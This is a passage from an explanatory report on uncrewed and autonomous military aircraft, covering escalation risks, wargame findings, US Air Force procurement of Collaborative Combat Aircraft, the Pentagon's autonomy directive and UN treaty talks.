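An enemy that expects little retaliation has less reason to hold its fire. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they think the rival won't respond. In the CNAS survey, 72 percent of Americans would have shot down a drone over disputed territory, but only 45 percent would have shot down a crewed aircraft. State teams in the 2015 wargame "did not hesitate" to destroy drones they found in their territory.

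Iran's behaviour in 2019 fits this. One of its commanders said that Iran had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American patrol plane flying near the drone with 35 people aboard. He had an obvious interest in making Iran look restrained, but shooting only at the drone was also the safer choice.

Countries may also be tempted to seize uncrewed vehicles. In 2016 China took an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation. The United States replied that the drone was a sovereign vessel and that taking it was unlawful. CNA uses the case to show how a country can exceed what its rival will tolerate without knowing the limit.

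Restraint may not last if the losses continue. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones, because each loss takes away more of its ability to operate.

### When machines react to machines

The evidence on autonomous weapons is thinner and comes mainly from games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a fictional conflict in which China, the United States and its allies all use many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has published an account of the main moves:

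1. After China declares that it will impose its will on the region, the United States launches a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for advising commanders. It has little effect, because the carrier isn't very modern.
2. The United States and Japan hold naval exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China only watches.
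3. On its AI's advice, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side can't see the point, and the blockade fails.
4. China starts unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is sunk.
5. The allies send submarine hunters, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The allies sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China launches a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffer casualties and withdraw.

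The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate move has consequences its makers did not expect. Speed was probably not the only cause, because two mistakes did not require anyone to act within seconds. The allies could not understand why China's AI had chosen such a small blockade, and China treated empty ships and aircraft as low-risk targets.

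How each side combined people and machines also mattered. China left many decisions to software but still had people in its submarine, so it made moves its opponents couldn't interpret and lost lives when they hit back. The allies kept people in charge of most decisions and put more machines in the line of fire. RAND considers the Chinese combination the most likely to escalate and the allied one the least likely. The allied approach had a military disadvantage, however, because it let China decide when to escalate.

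Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The threat is convincing only if nobody can easily stop the systems, but this can also cause escalation that both sides wanted to avoid.

Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes three dangers. A country that fears losing within minutes may strike first. A weapon built to exploit every opening may attack during a pause that the enemy meant as an offer to talk. Russia could mistake swarms sent to destroy radars and command posts in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, because it uses some of the same systems for both conventional and nuclear operations.

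In a simple model, speed is dangerous when each response is stronger than the last. Suppose each response is *r* times as strong as the one before, so that after *n* exchanges the fighting is *r*ⁿ times as intense as at the start. Suppose also that leaders need 20 minutes to step in. If human commanders take 10 minutes per exchange, there are two exchanges before leaders can act. If machines take 30 seconds, there are 40.

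| Strength of each response compared with the last | After 2 exchanges | After 40 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% stronger | 1.2 times the start | 45 times the start |
| Equal | No change | No change |
| 10% weaker | 0.8 times the start | 0.01 times the start |

The faster weapons act, the greater the effect of the rule they follow. Designers could limit the risk of escalation by having an autonomous weapon fire only at whatever attacked it, and then wait for orders. Even this may fail if the two sides measure harm differently, because each could escalate while believing it was only matching the other.

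In 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop games, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, to test whether AI makes leaders more aggressive. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Only some knew how much AI the rival was using. The first responses of those who knew and those who didn't showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

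The result counts against the idea that experienced officials will panic because of a rival's AI. But with only 29 players, the games could have missed a small or moderate effect. People also made every decision for the players' side, at human speed, so the games didn't test what happens when weapons respond to each other. There is more reason to worry about incidents like the one in 2003, when a Patriot missile hit an American jet, apparently without anyone intending to fire it. If a similar mistake killed a rival's pilot during a crisis, the rival might not believe it was an accident.

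### More incidents, less danger in each

The overall risk can be written as

risk = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates.

Removing the crew probably raises the number of incidents and lowers the chance that each one escalates. The table below uses invented numbers for two rivals that start with ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each incident having a 3 percent chance of escalating.

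| Situation | Incidents per year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft only | 10 | 3% | 0.30 |
| Drones replace them; each incident a tenth as dangerous | 50 | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Drones replace them; each incident a third as dangerous | 50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Drones fly as well; each drone incident a tenth as dangerous | 10 crewed + 50 drone | 3% and 0.3% | 0.45 |

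If removing the crew makes incidents five times as frequent, the overall risk of escalation stays the same when each incident is a fifth as dangerous as before. The risk halves if each is a tenth as dangerous and rises by two-thirds if each is a third as dangerous.

The last row may be the most realistic. The U-2 flew about as much after the Global Hawk drone arrived as it had before, and Russia sent both drones and jets into NATO airspace in 2025. If drones add to crewed flights without replacing any, they increase the total risk, no matter how safe each drone incident is.

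The CNAS survey allows a very rough estimate of whether drones raise or lower the risk of escalation. Multiplying the shares of Americans who would send a drone, shoot one down and escalate after losing one gives 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or about 0.086. If 42 percent would send a crewed aircraft, the equivalent figure for crewed aircraft is 0.121, so drones lower the risk by nearly 30 percent. If only 10 percent would, the figure is 0.029, and drones triple the risk. Neither result is a forecast, because approving an action in a survey isn't the same as deciding on it in a crisis. The result also depends heavily on how much more often governments send aircraft when nobody is aboard, which is the number researchers know least about.

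The formula also treats incidents as separate events. If a country loses patience after its tenth lost drone, the tenth incident is much more dangerous than the first. Autonomy could also make each incident more dangerous if a drone can fire back without orders.

### Rules for encounters

Ships and aircraft follow rules meant to prevent collisions and misunderstandings, but many of these are written for craft with a crew aboard. Some require a lookout, and others cover only crewed vessels, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). In the 2015 wargame, teams that tried to escort drones out of their airspace had trouble because they didn't know how to contact the operators.

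Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, proposes new rules in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), with the United States and China mainly in mind. Both countries would:

- share radio frequencies that crewed ships and aircraft could use to contact uncrewed ones
- avoid blinding the sensors or cutting the control links of the other side's uncrewed vehicles
- operate uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise the danger to other aircraft
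- keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines.

He also suggests a standard signal for a vehicle that is out of control, and areas that both sides would keep free of armed uncrewed vehicles.

Each side can check some of these rules by watching where a drone flies, what lights and markings it has, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. It can't tell whether a person or software is controlling the drone, or how the drone will respond to an attack. Those details mattered most in RAND's game, so the rules that could prevent the worst misunderstandings are also the hardest to verify. China is also wary of inspections, which some of its experts believe favour the stronger side.

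Older agreements have had some success. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972, and collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, although Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreements to limit weapons along their border, and when their troops fought in 2020 they used fists and clubs instead of guns, though men still died. Shugart accepts that no rule would have saved the Reaper over the Black Sea, because a state that wants to break the rules can do so.

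Shugart tested his proposals in a tabletop exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused. Shugart argues that they would give up little by doing so, because the United States would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway. Breaking Defense compares following the rules unilaterally to driving carefully, which makes a crash less likely even if other people drive recklessly.

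The rules would be least dependable in a serious crisis. Shugart's draft allows either side to exempt its uncrewed vehicles from the rules at any time, except for the ban on nuclear weapons. He expects that leaders might do so because uncrewed vehicles give them a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to act more forcefully without risking lives. A government that wants to keep that option has a reason to leave the rules vague.

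## How armed forces have decided so far

### The one-third goal of 2001

In its defence law for fiscal year 2001, the US Congress told the military to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. Deep-strike aircraft attack targets far behind enemy lines. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and pushed for the goals, believed that Americans would never again accept casualties on the scale of past wars.

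The military missed both goals. In 2010 it had many Predators and Reapers, but no uncrewed aircraft that could get through strong air defences to bomb a target. In 2015 it had thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but no combat units equipped with uncrewed fighting vehicles.

The aircraft goal failed even though prototypes existed. Boeing's experimental X-45A flew in 2002 and dropped a guided bomb in a test in 2004. But in 2006 the Pentagon ended the joint Air Force and Navy programme behind it. The Air Force turned to a new bomber, and the Navy continued alone with the X-47B, which landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. Hoehn and colleagues describe the Navy's next plan, a fighter-sized drone for surveillance and light strikes. The Navy abandoned that plan too, and is buying an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, instead.

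Driverless ground technology was much further behind. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless cars across 142 miles of desert, partly to help meet the goal set by Congress, and the best car travelled a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, but they did not have to operate under fire. The Army had put most of its hopes for combat robots into a huge programme called Future Combat Systems, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled its vehicles in 2009.

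The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also changed what commanders wanted. Their opponents had almost no air defences, so a slow drone that could watch a road all day was more useful than one that could evade radar. The military bought many uncrewed aircraft, but not the kind Congress had asked for.

Despite missing the goal, the Pentagon predicted in 2006, the year it ended the joint programme, that about 45 percent of its future long-range strike force would be uncrewed.

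### What the US Air Force is buying

The U.S. Air Force signed production contracts for both Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs in June 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* that the contracts came months ahead of schedule because both designs had already met the service's requirements. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said he intended to have at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026).

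Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, calls the US Air Force's new goal a step up from its recent plans. The minimum of 500 is still only half the 1,000 that Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, used as a planning figure in 2023. The budget request for 2027 would pay for 30 to 40 aircraft. If the Air Force bought 35 a year from 2027 to 2032, it would have about 210, so it has to average more than twice that rate to reach 500.

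Meink also wants 500 of the cheaper drones planned to replace the Reaper, with the first 100 in service by 2029. Together, the two programmes make up the goal of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032 reported in Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft*.

The US Air Force plans to keep crewed fighters rather than give them up to pay for uncrewed aircraft. It wants 1,509 fighters in combat units by 2035, about 40 percent of them F-35s (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035*). The F-47, a crewed stealth fighter that Boeing is developing, is to replace the F-22. Aviation Week's *USAF Outlines New Fighter Goals, May Eye Bombers, CCAs For Help* reports that the Air Force has told Congress it needs steady funding and a healthy industrial base to reach its target.

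If both plans succeed, CCAs will make up about a quarter of the combined fleet of fighters and CCAs. That is less than the third Congress wanted by 2010, though Congress was counting strike aircraft rather than fighters. Five hundred CCAs would be enough to assign two to each of 250 fighters, leaving about five in six fighters without any.

### What the pilot still does

Under the plan, the pilot of a crewed fighter decides what the group does, and the CCAs fly ahead to look for targets, carry extra missiles or draw fire. The Air Force says the CCAs will extend the fighters' reach and awareness and help them survive. General Wilsbach, its chief of staff, stressed numbers, saying in a statement that CCAs change how the service can "generate mass in highly contested environments".

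Hoehn and colleagues describe a more independent alternative, in which uncrewed fighters clear the sky of hostile aircraft before the crewed aircraft arrive. Unless other sensors identified the aircraft, the uncrewed fighters would have to tell hostile from friendly themselves, a task that stays with a person when a pilot is kept nearby.

Controlling a CCA from a nearby crewed aircraft also makes the link harder to jam. A signal from a pilot 20 kilometres away reaches the CCA 25 times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter 100 kilometres away. The drawback is that someone has to fly within 20 kilometres of an aircraft sent into combat.

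The pilot may also be too busy dodging a missile to study a CCA's radar picture, and if the fighter is lost, its CCAs lose their controller. The Air Force is also developing a portable ground-control system, so it is not relying on fighter pilots alone. A special unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how to use the aircraft. Meink expects them to perform "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today", which suggests the division of labour could change.

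### Turkey, China and a European fighter

Turkey had more reason than most countries to skip crewed fighters. It has a strong drone industry, and in 2019 the United States removed it from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey had planned to fly F-35s from its assault ship *Anadolu*, and adapted the ship for drones instead. It has also developed an uncrewed combat aircraft, the Kizilelma.

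Losing access to the F-35 pushed Turkey towards uncrewed aircraft, but Turkey still sees a need for crewed fighters. It is developing a crewed stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy 20 Typhoons from Britain.

China is pursuing both kinds too. It has a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and many Western analysts expect the second crew member to direct drones. In December 2024 two new tailless combat jets were seen flying over Chinese cities, and in September 2025 China displayed several large uncrewed jets at a parade in Beijing. Their appearance at a parade doesn't show whether they work, and China publishes little about how it would use them.

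Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme and want it in service in 2035. They plan to put a pilot in it and have uncrewed aircraft fly alongside. The Royal Air Force started more modestly in 2025 by introducing StormShroud, a small drone that jams enemy radars to protect its Typhoons and F-35s.

These choices show that few air force leaders are ready to rely on uncrewed fighters alone. The choices are weaker evidence that the leaders are right, because air forces watch one another closely and former pilots run most of them.

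### The case for replacing the pilot

In November 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of a swarm of small drones and mocked the people still building crewed fighters such as the F-35. He added that crewed fighters were "obsolete in the age of drones" and would only get pilots killed.

The video was poor evidence for the claim because small battery-powered drones can't fly hundreds of miles or carry a 12-foot missile. An uncrewed aircraft that could do a fighter's job would need a jet engine, a radar and plenty of fuel, which would make it more expensive than a small drone.

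Michael Byrnes, an Air Force officer who flew drones, had made a better argument ten years earlier in the article "Nightfall". He expected air combat to favour whichever side could observe, decide and act faster, and thought a machine would eventually beat any pilot at all three. The AlphaDogfight result in 2020 fits his prediction, at least for close combat with perfect information. In 2015 the Navy Secretary, Ray Mabus, said the F-35 should be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought.

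The most persuasive argument against buying new crewed fighters is that they stay in service for decades. The F-16 first flew in 1974 and the Air Force still uses it. An F-47 delivered in the 2030s could still be flying in the 2070s, so buying one is a bet that software won't be able to replace its pilot 40 years from now. That bet looks risky given how fast AI has improved since 2020. Buying crewed fighters also leaves less money for uncrewed ones, which an air force can build in larger numbers and replace sooner.

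Kendall responded in December 2024 that he respected Musk as an engineer but that Musk was not a warfighter. He thought Musk's vision might come true within decades rather than centuries. That summer, Kendall had paused the programme that became the F-47 to reconsider whether the Air Force needed it. Major General Joseph Kunkel, who oversaw the Air Force's planning for future forces, said in 2025 that the review had compared many options and found no more viable way to win control of heavily defended airspace. The review is secret, so outsiders can't check its assumptions about the uncrewed options.

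Jamming is the hardest problem for supporters of full replacement. With no crewed aircraft nearby, keeping a human decision for every attack requires a long-distance link that will survive a major war, and no one has demonstrated one.

An air force can put off part of the decision by buying some crewed fighters and ending the purchase early if uncrewed ones do well. That protects it against being wrong in either direction, but only if it is willing to stop buying, and large aircraft programmes are hard to end once factories and jobs depend on them.

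Many of the people making these arguments have something to sell. Lockheed Martin makes the F-35, while Anduril, General Atomics and the Turkish company Baykar make uncrewed combat aircraft and no crewed fighters. Musk's company SpaceX sells the Pentagon satellite communications, which remotely operated aircraft need. Boeing profits either way, since it is building both the crewed F-47 and Australia's uncrewed MQ-28. A mixed fleet suits Boeing best but also gives every other company a share of the sales, which may not be a coincidence. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer test results to manufacturers' predictions.

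### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Armed forces that buy an uncrewed fighter must still decide what it may do. In the United States, the main rules on this are in Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in 2012. The directive is Pentagon policy rather than law, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who use a weapon must follow the laws of war, safety rules and their orders, but they don't have to control it continuously. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Operators must have controls they can understand and a clear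 way to switch the weapon off.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before use in the field. The 2023 version lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. It exempts some weapons, including automatic defences that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks while an operator supervises.

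A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the reviews as long as it has no mode in which it can select targets by itself. A CCA that fires only at aircraft an operator has chosen would probably qualify. If a software update later let it choose its own targets, it would need the reviews. Under the definition, a semi-autonomous CCA that loses its link may finish an attack an operator has already ordered, but it may not pick a new target.

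### What the directive leaves open

Nobody has officially defined "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A weapon that attacks missiles over an empty sea presumably needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles in a town. But this flexibility also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to say that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

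The phrase "specific target group" causes a similar problem. A Just Security article gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the phrase allows the drones to search for them one by one. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. The drones might not be able to distinguish them from other tanks in that area that nobody selected.

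The directive also focuses on the weapon, although software may already have done much of the target selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for a strike like the one at Minab, where an AI-enabled system reportedly recommended the target.

According to Just Security, the natural reading of US policy is that the military doesn't currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. There are no reports that it has used one, but the Pentagon has not said so directly and has shared little about which weapons have gone through the review process.

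In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that officials developing AI-enabled weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's separate guidelines for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The revision ordered in 2026

The last published revision of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems dates from January 2023 and changed little. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news story, described the core of the policy as unchanged. According to Inside Defense, Michael Horowitz, who led the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change".

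The next update to the directive could matter more. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of military AI. It also says that the systems must be reliable and controllable and that commanders remain accountable. It does not specify which parts of the directive should change.

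Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would protect American troops from friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily approved weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American bases, in the hope that the country would restrict American access to them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that he asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

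The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain takes a similar position in different words. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence said weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean a person watching in real time or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

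That promise depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined the following year. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a person to approve every attack.

Many other governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons ended in Geneva without an agreement to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block a decision that the rest support. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

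Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons and raised procedural objections. In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

The states asked a group of government experts to draft an international text in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the decision a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

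China has supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons with an extreme combination of features, including that they cannot be switched off once launched and can evolve beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict very little.

All these proposals concern weapons that select their own targets, so none of them would stop an air force from removing its pilots.

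### Whether troops and pilots trust the machines

Soldiers under fire often need close air support, an attack by aircraft on enemies very near them. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American troops who direct these attacks from the ground. In their 2017 article "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones", they reported that the troops generally preferred an aircraft with a pilot aboard, especially when friendly forces were in danger. Many felt more comfortable with someone overhead who shared some of the risk and could see the ground.

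Several authors with drone experience, including Byrnes, disputed this the next year. They argued that ordinary troops had rarely worked with Reapers and simply preferred what they knew. According to Hoehn and colleagues, their counterexample was special operations forces, which directed many drone attacks in Iraq and Syria and may therefore be more comfortable asking for one.

Both sides could be right about the troops they describe. Experience may build trust, but special operations forces also get more training and may get more experienced drone crews, so comparing them with ordinary troops can't isolate the effect of experience. A better study would survey the same soldiers before and after they work with drones.

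Trust also isn't a measure of safety. In April 2011 a Predator's missile killed two American servicemen in Afghanistan whom other troops had mistaken for the Taliban. In June 2014 a crewed B-1 bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. Having people aboard did not help, because they were looking through a targeting camera that could not detect the infrared lights the soldiers wore to mark themselves as friendly.

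There is less research on pilots. DARPA tried to measure their trust in AI by fitting a training jet with sensors that recorded where the pilot looked. The pilot managed a wider battle while software handled the close fighting. A pilot who kept looking up to check on the software presumably trusted it less than one who concentrated on the wider battle. Observing behaviour is better than asking pilots for their opinion, but too much trust is as dangerous as too little, as the Patriot crews found in 2003.

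Officers may also support a weapon without trusting it. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, found signs of this when he surveyed students at American war colleges, and called it a "trust paradox". An officer might think AI-enabled drones are unreliable but want them because an enemy will have them. If so, large purchases are weak evidence that the buyers trust the weapons.

### Did pilots hold back the drones?

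A popular explanation for the slow arrival of uncrewed combat aircraft is that pilots run the Air Force and don't want to be replaced. Robert Gates gave some of the best evidence for this. He recalled that when he ran the CIA in 1992, the Air Force would not share the cost of developing an aircraft without a pilot. In 2008, as Defense Secretary, he said that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars was "like pulling teeth".

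Drone crews also had lower status. A 2013 Brookings study found that, over five years, drone pilots were promoted to major at a rate 13 percent lower than other officers. The same year, the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators and others who affected combat from a distance, but withdrew it within about two months, after veterans objected that it would outrank the Bronze Star. But the promotion gap may have other causes. Drone pilots worked long shifts that left little time for the courses that help officers advance, and the Air Force had not always sent its strongest candidates to the job.

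In *Air Force UAVs: The Secret History* (2010), Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force officer, attributes the service's slow early adoption of drones more to immature technology, high costs and competition from satellites and crewed spy planes than to pilots' prejudice.

The 2001 goals offer a rough test of whether pilot culture was the main obstacle. If it was, the Army should have done much better with ground vehicles than the Air Force did with aircraft. It did no better, and most of its supply trucks, which carry little prestige, are still not automated. Difficult technology is a simpler explanation for both failures. Tank crews may have their own attachment to crewed vehicles, but nobody has shown that they blocked a robot that worked.

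Culture could still explain which aircraft the services chose. The Reaper fleet grew fastest, and it mostly did a job that fighter pilots didn't want. The uncrewed strike aircraft that would have competed with crewed jets never got past the prototype stage. But those aircraft were also harder to build, so technical difficulty could explain the pattern too.

Hegseth has acted as though organisation is part of the problem. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own branch (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command was still taking shape two months later, when an internal memo set deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo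 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In the 1990s the Air Force lacked senior officers whose careers depended on uncrewed systems. The command should at least create some, though they will be biased in favour of those systems.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) leaves the fighter pilot in charge, so it is a weak test of whether pilot culture has changed. If trials show that CCAs can do some missions just as well without a crewed fighter nearby, and the Air Force still insists on sending one, pilot culture will be a much more likely explanation than it is for the failures of 2010.
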